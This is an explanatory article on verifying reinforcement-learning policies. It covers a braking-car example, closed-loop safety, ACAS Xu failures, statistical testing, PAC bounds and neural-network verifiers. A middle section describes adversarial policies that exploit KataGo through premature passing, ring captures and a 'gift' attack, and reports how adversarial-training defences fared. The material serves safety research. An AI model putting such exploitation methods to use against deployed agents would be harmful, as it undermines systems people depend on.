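# Challenges for reinforcement-learning safety: the state space, observations and planning over time

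## What does it mean to verify a reinforcement-learning system?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. After each action the system receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. Its uses include robot control, automated driving, game playing and the design of medical treatment plans (Landers and Doryab, 2023, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*). In some of these, a bad action can injure someone, so good average performance is not enough. Verifying such a system means proving mathematically that every behaviour covered by a model of it meets a stated requirement.

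Proofs of this kind are hard for three reasons. A learned system can face far more situations than anyone could check one at a time. It acts on sensor readings, which may not match its actual surroundings. The harm from an action may appear only many steps later.

### A car that must brake

Picture a car on a straight road with a stationary obstacle ahead. Two numbers describe the situation completely: the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Together they make up the state, meaning everything about a system and its surroundings that determines what can happen next. The state space is the set of all states the system could be in, here all the possible pairs of d and v. Once a second the car takes an action, a braking strength u between 0 and 6, and the next state (marked with a prime) follows from two equations:

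d' = d − v

v' = max(0, v − u)

The car covers v metres during the second, and then its speed drops by u, though never below zero. A collision has happened when d is 0 or less.

What the car still lacks is a policy, the learned rule that turns what a system perceives into an action. A policy is usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers or more. This one has the same form but only two units, with numbers picked by hand:

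u = 6(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)), where x = v − 0.2d

The function ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Here x is large when the car is going fast for the distance it has left. If x is 0 or less, both ReLU terms are zero and the car does not brake. If x is between 0 and 1, only the first term is nonzero, so u = 6x. If x is 1 or more, the two terms differ by 1 and the car brakes at full strength, u = 6. At 10 m/s, for example, the car coasts when the obstacle is at least 50 m away, brakes with strength 2.4 at 48 m, and brakes fully at 45 m or less.

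The car starts 30 m away at 15 m/s and brakes fully three times. Its distance falls from 30 m to 15, 6 and then 3, while its speed falls from 15 m/s to 9, 3 and then 0, so it stops with 3 m to spare.

### Reward and value

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. In the version that Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use, it has five parts:

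- a set of states S
- a set of actions A
- a transition function P, which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'
- a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each state
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. For the braking car, every probability is 0 or 1 because d, v and u determine the next state exactly.

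The return is the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … of rewards over a run. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a particular policy. The Bellman equation expresses the value of a state recursively, as the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

Training aims for high value, but a high-value policy can still be unsafe because value is an average. Suppose a designer subtracts one point for every second the car is on the road and 1,000 points for a collision. Without discounting, a collision in one run out of 100,000 lowers the average by a hundredth of a point, so a policy with that risk has a higher value than a collision-free policy that takes a tenth of a second longer per run. The safety requirement therefore has to be specified separately from the reward.

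### The closed loop

Policy, sensors and environment together form a closed loop, since each action shapes what the sensors deliver next. One line describes a step of it:

s' = f(s, policy(observation(s)))

Here f is the physics, which for the car is the two equations above. The observation is what the system receives from its sensors or inputs in state s.

This formula shows all three difficulties. A safety claim has to hold for all s in some set of starting states, and even the car has infinitely many of those. The policy uses the output of the observation function instead of the true state, so sensor errors can change its actions. At 10 m/s, if the rangefinder reads 50 m when the obstacle is 45 m away, the policy doesn't brake, though it would brake fully if the reading were correct. Some sensors also miss part of the state entirely, which is called partial observability. Finally, each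 output of f becomes its next input during a run, so one late decision can determine what happens many steps later.

### What counts as a proof

A specification states precisely what the system must always or eventually do. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) specifies safety for loops with a neural-network controller. It fixes a set of initial states, a goal set, a set of unsafe states for each step, and a horizon T, the number of steps the claim covers. The loop is safe if every run from an initial state reaches the goal set by step T (the reach property) and no run enters an unsafe state at any step up to T (the avoid property). The definition also allows a bounded disturbance at every step, so each state has a set of possible successors, and the avoid property must hold for all of them.

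For the car, the avoid property is that d stays above 0. A reach property might be that the car comes to rest within 10 m of the obstacle. Without a property like this, a useless policy that always brakes fully would pass, even if it stopped the car far from the obstacle. Landers and Doryab use the older names for these two kinds of property, safety (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens).

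Some claims about the car take one line to prove. In every state where the obstacle is at most 30 m away and the speed is at least 18 m/s, x is at least 18 − 0.2 × 30 = 12, which is more than 1, so the car brakes fully. This argument covers infinitely many states and needs no trial run. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes the general problem in the same form, as showing that a network's output lies in a set Y whenever its input lies in a set X.

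With larger networks a program has to do this work, and it may return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Liu and colleagues call a method sound if it returns "holds" only when the property holds, and complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that isn't there. Many practical tools are sound but not complete, because they calculate with over-approximations, which are sets that contain every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. If the car's true distance after some step lies between 4 and 9 m, a tool that computes a range of 2 to 10 m has proved that there is no collision at that step. A tool that computes −1 to 10 m can't rule out a collision, even though the car is safe.

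Falsification tries to refute the claim that a system meets its specification by finding one concrete behaviour that violates it. If the search finds none, the claim may still be false. Falsification is often combined with verification. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) includes it as the part of its procedure that needs the least computation. In the paper's experiments, simulating a dense sample of starting conditions was enough to find most of the failing runs.

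### One decision or a whole run

The one-line proof above covers only a single decision, so it does not establish that the car avoids the obstacle. Starting 30 m away at 18 m/s, the car brakes fully, as proved, and a second later it is 12 m away at 12 m/s. After another second it has hit the obstacle. No policy could have prevented the collision, since stopping from 18 m/s takes 18 + 12 + 6 = 36 m.

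If the car starts faster, 240 m away at 48 m/s (about 173 km/h), the policy itself is at fault.

| Step | Distance under the policy (m) | Speed (m/s) | Braking | Distance with full braking from the start (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 48 | 0 | 240 |
| 1 | 192 | 48 | 6 | 192 |
| 2 | 144 | 42 | 6 | 150 |
| 3 | 102 | 36 | 6 | 114 |
| 4 | 66 | 30 | 6 | 84 |
| 5 | 36 | 24 | 6 | 60 |
| 6 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 42 |
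| 7 | −6 (collision) | 12 | – | 30 |

At step 0, x is exactly 0 and the car coasts. Full braking from that moment would have stopped it with 24 m to spare. One second later, it needs 216 m to stop and has only 192 m. It takes the best available action at every step from then on but still crashes, so someone who inspected only the last few decisions would find nothing to correct. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) identifies this as a central obstacle to repairing a controller. The decision that needs changing may come several steps before the visible violation, and changing it also alters what happens afterwards.

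Marzari and colleagues make the same distinction with a robot that steers by lidar, a laser range sensor. An example of a claim about one decision is that the robot never moves forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its readings are slightly off. A claim about the whole run would be that no path from any permitted starting state ends in a collision. They point out that a policy can be robust at each step and still fail over a long run, because small errors compound.

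Claims about runs also take much more computation to check. Each ReLU in a network is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and an exact method may in the worst case have to go through all of them. Landers and Doryab explain that checking t decisions in a row is like checking one network t times as large, which raises the worst case to 2ᵗⁿ patterns. The car's policy has two ReLUs, so there are at most four patterns for one step and 2²⁰, or about a million, for ten.

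### Why a verified component does not make a verified loop

Much of the early work on neural-network verification used one test case, an early prototype of the ACAS Xu system, which tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers had compressed a very large lookup table of advisories into 45 small neural networks. Researchers tried to prove statements about those networks, for instance that they command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and closing in. Control engineers call such statements open-loop because they concern a single run of the network and leave out how the aircraft responds.

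In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the system achieves its purpose of preventing collisions between aircraft. They assumed conditions that favored the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the state to a grid before feeding it to the networks. They then divided the unsafe states (less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with no vertical separation left) into about 1.27 million pieces and worked backwards from each, looking for a path that began outside the system's operating range.

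The method usually found such paths in under a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path. They did obtain a proof, but it covers only the rounded system, under those ideal conditions, with the aircraft's own speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found another failure in the original system.

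Proofs about components are still useful. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that they contribute to the safety of a whole system when someone has also justified their assumptions and the interfaces between the parts. The choice of property to prove also matters. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, describes a method called VerSAILLE that starts from the whole control loop. Engineers first prove that a set of permitted actions keeps the system safe indefinitely, and then derive from it a requirement on the network alone. The safety guarantee then holds for any network that meets the requirement. For the car, such a requirement would be to always leave enough room to stop. "Brake hard when close" is weaker, because the car that coasted at 240 m met it without leaving enough room to stop.

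### How researchers sort the methods

The distinction between single decisions and sequences was already in place in 2017, when van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA memorandum, catalogued what one could hope to check. They separated checks before operation from checks during it, because a system that goes on learning after deployment can invalidate any earlier proof. The main entries of their catalogue were these:

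| What to check | Before operation | During operation |
|---|---|---|
| State-action mappings ("in these states, never do this") | Possible if learning has stopped and the same state always gives the same action | Re-check the few states that an update has changed |
| Action sequences | Possible only with a model of the environment | Watch the actions as they come, with no model |
| Assumptions | Check the training data, e.g. the range of each variable | Monitor what instruments can measure, and flag unfamiliar inputs |

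Van Wesel and Goodloe's worked example was an automatic gearbox that learns when to shift. One requirement, "never shift down in first gear", is a state-action mapping, and another, "never shift twice in immediate succession", is a rule about sequences. Keeping the engine below 6,000 rpm is harder because it requires predicting what a shift will do. If the prediction comes from a model learned during training, the requirement weakens to a probability, such as a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 of exceeding the limit. They also listed the designers' assumptions, such as that the road is never steeper than 20%. They sorted such assumptions into four layers (environment, platform, data and algorithm) and warned that a failure in a lower layer can undermine those above it.

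The model they refer to is again the function f. They noted that without it, any action could lead to any state, so every sequence is possible. They judged that, with the tools of the day, formal verification of machine-learning systems was impractical or impossible in most cases.

By July 2026, Marzari and colleagues had classified verification methods along three axes. The first, paradigm, separates formal methods, which determine whether a car can ever collide, from probabilistic methods, which estimate how likely a collision is. The second, temporal scope, separates step-wise methods, which examine one decision, from multi-step methods, which examine the policy's interaction with its environment over time. The third is the strength of the guarantee, which can be sound, sound and complete, or probabilistic. They also rate each method's "RL readiness", meaning whether it works on a trained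 policy as it stands or needs the policy substantially simplified first. Finally, they describe a newer kind of problem, which is to find the full set of states in which a policy picks an unsafe action. This set is more useful than a yes-or-no answer for retraining the policy, but harder to compute.

The methods are spread very unevenly over these categories. Only three of the approaches in the survey's main comparison are multi-step, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. This count slightly understates multi-step work, since the survey classes the tool NNV 2.0 as step-wise while *Vancomycert* counts NNV among the closed-loop verifiers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* also cites closed-loop verification of learned controllers, including an emergency-braking system. Still, Marzari and colleagues call step-wise verification the most mature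 part of the field and report that multi-step verification does not yet have standard benchmarks.

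## Why is testing not enough to cover the state space?

The braking car has only two state variables, so a tester could test nearly all of the car's states. Dividing the ranges of distance and speed into 100 intervals each gives 10,000 cells, and a computer can simulate a run from every cell in moments. The state of a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, has twelve variables: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Dividing each of their ranges into 100 intervals gives 100¹² = 10²⁴ cells. At a billion simulated runs per second, one run per cell would take about 32 million years. Richard Bellman, the mathematician behind the Bellman equation, called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

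Even one run per cell would not show that the car is safe, because a cell can contain both safe and unsafe states. When the car starts at 48 m/s from 220, 270 and 320 m, it stops with 4, 6 and 8 m to spare. These tests miss the crash from 240 m shown in the previous section's table, and between each neighbouring pair of test distances is a band about 27 m wide from which the car crashes. This happens because the car covers 48 m per step while it coasts, so its starting distance affects where it first brakes. It can stop if it first brakes at 222 m but not at 200 m. Ruling out such bands takes an argument about whole regions of states, which neural-network verifiers provide.

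### Which states a policy visits

Testers usually start the system in a few plausible states and let it run, rather than working through a grid of states. The system's own actions then determine which states come up. The car's run from 30 m at 15 m/s passes through only four states, and repeating it a thousand times adds no others.

Training has the same limitation, because the system learns from the states it reaches while training. Random exploratory actions widen the range somewhat. But in complex environments some states will hardly ever come up, and visiting them all can be infeasible, as Prashant and Easwaran (2026) point out in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*.

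This matters for the value function too. A neural network that estimates values returns a number for any state, including states far from its training data. For those states the number is an extrapolation, but it looks the same as a well-founded estimate.

### What a clean test record shows

If a policy fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance equals 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the rate were higher, all n runs would succeed less than 5% of the time.

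Ten thousand clean runs show only that the failure rate is below 0.03%. A fleet that made a million such runs a day could still have up to 300 failures a day. It would take 300,000 clean runs to support the failure-rate limit in van Wesel and Goodloe's gearbox example, which is 1 in 100,000. The count has to restart from zero whenever further training changes the policy.

The rule also assumes that the tests draw their starting states and disturbances from the same distribution as real use. Below 42 m/s, the car's policy avoids every collision that full braking could have avoided. If a tester draws 10,000 starts at up to 40 m/s, each with enough room to stop, all 10,000 runs will pass, and the 0.03% bound will be correct for starts like those. But on a track where the same car starts at 48 m/s from a random point between 264 and 360 m, it crashes in 56% of runs, even though it has room to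 stop from every one of those points.

A wet road would also break the assumption, by changing the physics so that familiar starts lead to unfamiliar states. An opponent who wants the system to fail breaks it more thoroughly, by choosing situations instead of drawing them at random. Even if a failure occurs only once in a billion ordinary runs, an opponent may be able to cause it every time.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

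The best-studied example comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible states. The attacks targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself (self-play). Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and this estimate serves as its value function. Before each move, KataGo also searches possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

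Researchers had reason to hope that self-play would find and remove weaknesses, since each version of the program faces an opponent as strong as itself. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how far KataGo fell short of that ideal by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of it. Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning had tampered with what the system observes, but this adversary could only make legal moves.

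The training resembled KataGo's own, with two changes. The adversary learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore had to be able to run the network on any position, but they didn't need to see its internal numbers. Because the adversary began with random play, they first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

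The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then added a hand-written rule against premature passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack against the patched program and got a different adversary, which leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program when that program played without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original program with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but it still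 lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It wins by reaching positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. In the games KataGo lost, its estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. KataGo's creator, David Wu, gives a likely explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players judge whether a group can survive partly from the points around its enclosed spaces, and the usual rule of thumb fails for groups that loop back on themselves. Such groups are rare in the training games, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and gets the looped ones wrong. People can make the same mistake at first, but a few examples usually correct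 it.

People can also carry out the attack. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. The computer adversary, with no further training, also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

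### The defences

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include positions from the ring attack, with about 0.08% of self-play games starting from them. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network from this training, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

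Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the same training on selected positions, in later and stronger networks. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The third defence changed the network design. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board mainly in small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misread large rings, so the researchers trained a program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

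They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Selected positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Selected positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
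| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Training this adversary took only 6% as much computation as training the network it beat.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo's search rose from 4,096 to 65,536 visits. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, finding attacks would take too much computation.

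But each defence worked best against the attacks it had trained on. After the nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries but not the latest one, whose rings differed in ways that barely matter to a human defender. More rounds would take a lot of computation, since finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training against them.

These results may not carry over fully to other systems. The attackers had a frozen copy of the program to practise on, and a defender that keeps learning during an attack might do better. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or aiming directly for an unexploitable strategy. But Go should be an easy case to defend, because the program is far better than any human, the attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and the rules never change.

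### Go in 2026

KataGo has continued to improve, and the win rates above come from older networks, so they don't measure how vulnerable the newer ones are. By 2026, volunteers had contributed about 95 million games to KataGo's public training run, which adopted a new and very strong network in April. KataGo has since added transformer networks, and *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the Go-analysis service AI Sensei, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights.

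Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but considers the underlying problem unsolved. Ring size, the spaces inside the ring and the surrounding groups can combine in too many ways for added examples to cover them all.

According to the news site 凤凰网, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing messy, foolish-looking moves (*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). This fits the earlier results, but it is an anecdote with no win rate.

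In a better-known human success that summer, the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo won a three-game series against KataGo with conventional play and a head start. PC Gamer reported the win in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. Shin had a two-stone handicap, which the newspaper 羊城晚报 put at about 17 points in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). It also reported that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.

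### Searching for rare failures

Testers can search for failures as an attacker would, instead of waiting for them to appear. KataGo had been in wide public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had previously exploited either of its weaknesses. They found the passing trick using 20.4 GPU-days of computation, or about three weeks on one graphics processor. The ring attack took about 2,200 GPU-days.

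Adaptive stress testing applies the same idea to systems without an opponent. A second reinforcement-learning system controls the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other cars. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance it uses. The penalty is needed because almost any vehicle will crash if enough goes wrong at once, and engineers want to know the most likely way it would crash.

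This kind of search finds examples of failure but not how often they occur, which importance sampling can estimate. Suppose the car starts 70 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s with a faulty brake line. In each of the first three seconds, the brakes have an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, and after that they always work. The car crashes only if they fail all three times, a one in a million chance, so ordinary simulation would need about a million runs to see one crash.

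With importance sampling, the tester raises the failure probability in the simulator from 0.01 to 0.5, and one run in eight then ends in a crash. To correct for the extra crashes, the tester weights each one by (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 millionths. An eighth of 8 millionths is one in a million, the correct crash probability. A thousand runs give this answer to within about 8%, while ordinary simulation would need around 140 million runs for the same precision. But the tester has to know what to make more common. If the real danger lies in the steering, simulating extra brake failures won't reveal it, and the estimate will be too low.

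Scenario generation looks for whole situations in which a policy does badly. The search tends to keep returning to the first weakness it can exploit, as the Go adversaries did with rings, so the scenarios it finds can lack variety. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method for policies that share an environment with other agents. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps a collection of different scenarios and tries to make each one as damaging as possible. MADRID is faster than the Go attacks because it doesn't have to train an adversary.

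To generate scenarios for further training, Prashant and Easwaran use sampled runs to draw two boundaries around the states that seem safe, one strict and one lenient. A generative network, trained on states the system has already visited, then produces new states between the boundaries, where safety is most in doubt. They train the policy on these new states. In their experiments, this tightened the safety estimates much more than adding random actions or random disturbances did.

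### Probably approximately correct guarantees

The rule of three is a simple case of a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. With 95% confidence ("probably"), the failure rate is within 3/n of zero ("approximately"). PAC theory gives similar guarantees in situations the rule doesn't cover.

The rule of three applies only to a policy chosen before the tests. If an engineer tests 1,000 policies and keeps one with a clean record, that record may be due to luck. To allow for this, the 3 in the rule becomes ln(1,000/0.05), or about 9.9. Ten thousand clean runs then show only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

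PAC theory also covers learning itself. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, defines a learning algorithm as (ε, δ)-PAC if, after a specified number of training runs, it returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a problem with S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps, the number of runs needed grows as

S × A × H³ / ε²

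ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Take the car with its 10,000 cells, seven braking strengths, ten steps and ε = 1. The formula gives 70 million runs. With 10²⁴ cells, as for the quadrotor, it gives 7 × 10²⁷, so the curse of dimensionality applies here as well.

Assumptions about structure can remove the number of states from the formula. For example, if rewards and transitions are linear functions of d known features, the number of runs grows as d³H⁴/ε². Steier warns against applying this result to features that a deep network has learned, because the linearity assumption may be false, which would make the guarantee misleading.

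A policy with nearly the best value can still be unsafe, so Prashant and Easwaran directly bound the probability of breaking a safety constraint, at a chosen level of confidence. Their method doesn't need a model of the physics, but it assumes that every starting state is safe and that the runs sampled in training are representative of those after deployment.

Guarantees for policies learned from a fixed set of past data rely on a similar assumption, which can be quantified with the concentrability coefficient. This coefficient measures how well the data cover the states that the new policy will visit. Roughly, if the policy spends 1% of its time in situations that make up only 0.001% of the data, the coefficient is at least 1,000, and the amount of data needed rises with it. If the policy reaches states that the data never include, the coefficient is infinite, and no amount of further data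 from the same source can guarantee an improvement without extra assumptions. This would happen if the car's records stopped at 40 m/s and the policy drove at 48 m/s. Steier advises engineers to estimate coverage before relying on such a guarantee and, if coverage is poor, to collect more data before deployment.

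## How can a policy be checked over a whole region of states?

A neural-network verifier checks a whole region of states at once. For the braking car, a region might be every state with a distance between 20 and 30 m and a speed between 10 and 12 m/s. The verifier calculates limits on the policy's output over that region. If every output within the limits is acceptable, the property holds throughout the region.

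### Interval arithmetic

The simplest way to get such limits is interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the calculation. The policy starts by computing x = v − 0.2d. Over this region, x is lowest when the car is slow and far away (10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4) and highest when it is fast and close (12 − 0.2 × 20 = 8). ReLU(x) then lies between 4 and 8, and ReLU(x − 1) between 3 and 7. The braking strength u is 6 times their difference, which gives these limits:

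lowest: 6 × (4 − 7) = −18

highest: 6 × (8 − 3) = 30

The limits are sound but too loose to be useful. The policy brakes with strength 6 in every state of the region, yet interval arithmetic can't rule out negative braking, which would speed the car up, because it treats ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) as unrelated. The lower limit combines ReLU(x) = 4, which requires x = 4, with ReLU(x − 1) = 7, which requires x = 8, so no state has both values. In a deep network, this kind of error tends to grow from layer to layer.

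### Linear bounds

A more precise method keeps each quantity as a formula in the network's inputs for as long as possible. Since x is at least 4 in this region, both ReLUs are on and return their inputs unchanged:

u = 6(x − (x − 1)) = 6

The x cancels, and one line of algebra proves that the car brakes fully everywhere in the region.

This gets harder when a ReLU is on in one part of the region and off in another. Keep the speeds at 10 to 12 m/s but take distances between 40 and 60 m. Now x lies between −2 and 4, and the true braking strength ranges from 0 to 6, while interval arithmetic gives −18 to 24. Neither ReLU has a single formula over this region, so the verifier encloses each one between two straight lines. Researchers call this linear relaxation. If a ReLU's input z ranges from a negative number a to a positive number b, then

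sz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a)

for any slope s between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph.

To get an upper limit on braking, the verifier combines the upper line for ReLU(x) with a lower line for ReLU(x − 1):

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) ≤ ⅔(x + 2) − s(x − 1)

With s = ⅔, the x cancels again and the right-hand side equals 2, so u is at most 12. Swapping the lines and using s = ½ shows in the same way that u is at least −6. These limits are still too wide, but they are at most half as wide as the interval ones. They depend a good deal on the choice of slope. If s could only be 0 or 1, the best limits would be −12 and 18. Some modern verifiers therefore tune the slopes with the kind of gradient-based optimisation used to train neural networks.

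### Branch and bound

A lower limit of −6 neither proves nor disproves that the policy never commands negative braking in this second region. The usual next step is branch and bound, which splits the region, calculates new limits for each part, and splits again any part where the result is still inconclusive.

| Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Range of x | Limits on braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
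| 40–60 | 10–12 | −2 to 4 | −6 to 12 | Split the distance |
| 40–50 | 10–12 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 6 | Proved |
| 50–60 | 10–12 | −2 to 2 | −3 to 9 | Split the distance |
| 55–60 | 10–12 | −2 to 1 | 0 to 6 | Proved |
| 50–55 | 10–12 | −1 to 2 | −2 to 8 | Split the speed |
| 50–55 | 10–11 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 6 | Proved |
| 50–55 | 11–12 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 6 | Proved |

After three splits, the proved pieces cover the whole region. Splitting works because a smaller piece leaves fewer ReLUs undecided, and the straight lines fit the undecided ones more closely.

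A verifier can also split on whether each ReLU is on or off. Three of the four on/off patterns in the car's network correspond to no braking, partial braking and full braking. The fourth, with only ReLU(x − 1) on, is impossible because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1. Together these cases give the exact range, 0 to 6. Splitting the inputs suits networks with few inputs, like this one, but an image classifier has thousands, so verifiers usually split on its ReLUs instead.

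If the property is false, no amount of splitting will prove it. Many verifiers therefore try to falsify the property, by running the network on inputs that seem likely to violate it, before they attempt a proof.

### Exact solvers

An exact solver turns the question into constraints. The input must lie in the region, each layer of the network must follow from the one before it, and the output must violate the property. Any solution to these constraints is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

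All of these constraints are linear except the ReLUs. Mixed-integer programming handles a ReLU with an extra variable b that can only be 0 (off) or 1 (on). The equation y = ReLU(z) then becomes four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + M(1 − b), y ≤ Mb

Here M is a number larger than any possible absolute value of z. Setting b = 1 forces y = z, and setting b = 0 forces y = 0. The solver still has to determine which of the many on/off patterns are possible.

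Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which handle logical combinations of arithmetic constraints, face the same problem. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones most of the case-splitting by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It stores the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first allows values that violate the ReLU function. It then repairs one violated constraint at a time, and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

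Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit per query. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three, and the four SMT solvers each solved at most two.

Another way to save work is to check fewer inputs. In *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory reported verifying a collision-avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning. They first narrowed down which inputs mattered for safety, then gave the solver only those.

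### Why the exact problem is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a problem known to be hard, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them.

Write true as 1 and false as 0. One ReLU is enough to evaluate the example clause:

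1 − ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C)

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. A network can evaluate n clauses this way and add up the results, which total n exactly when every clause is satisfied. Each input must also be exactly 0 or 1. One way to ensure this is to require that A − ReLU(2A − 1), the distance from A to the nearer of 0 and 1, equals 0, and likewise for the other inputs.

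A verifier that could always decide quickly whether this network can output n would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. All known algorithms for 3-SAT take exponential time in the worst case. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, so the verification problem is in NP as well as NP-hard, which makes it NP-complete.

The result concerns the worst case. Many trained networks are much easier to verify than networks built to encode logic puzzles, as the aircraft example shows.

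### ACAS Xu, then and now

The best-known test for network verifiers comes from the ACAS Xu prototype, which Bak and Tran later showed to be unsafe as a whole system. The prototype's original lookup table took up more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about fitting it on certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that replaced it need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, namely "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

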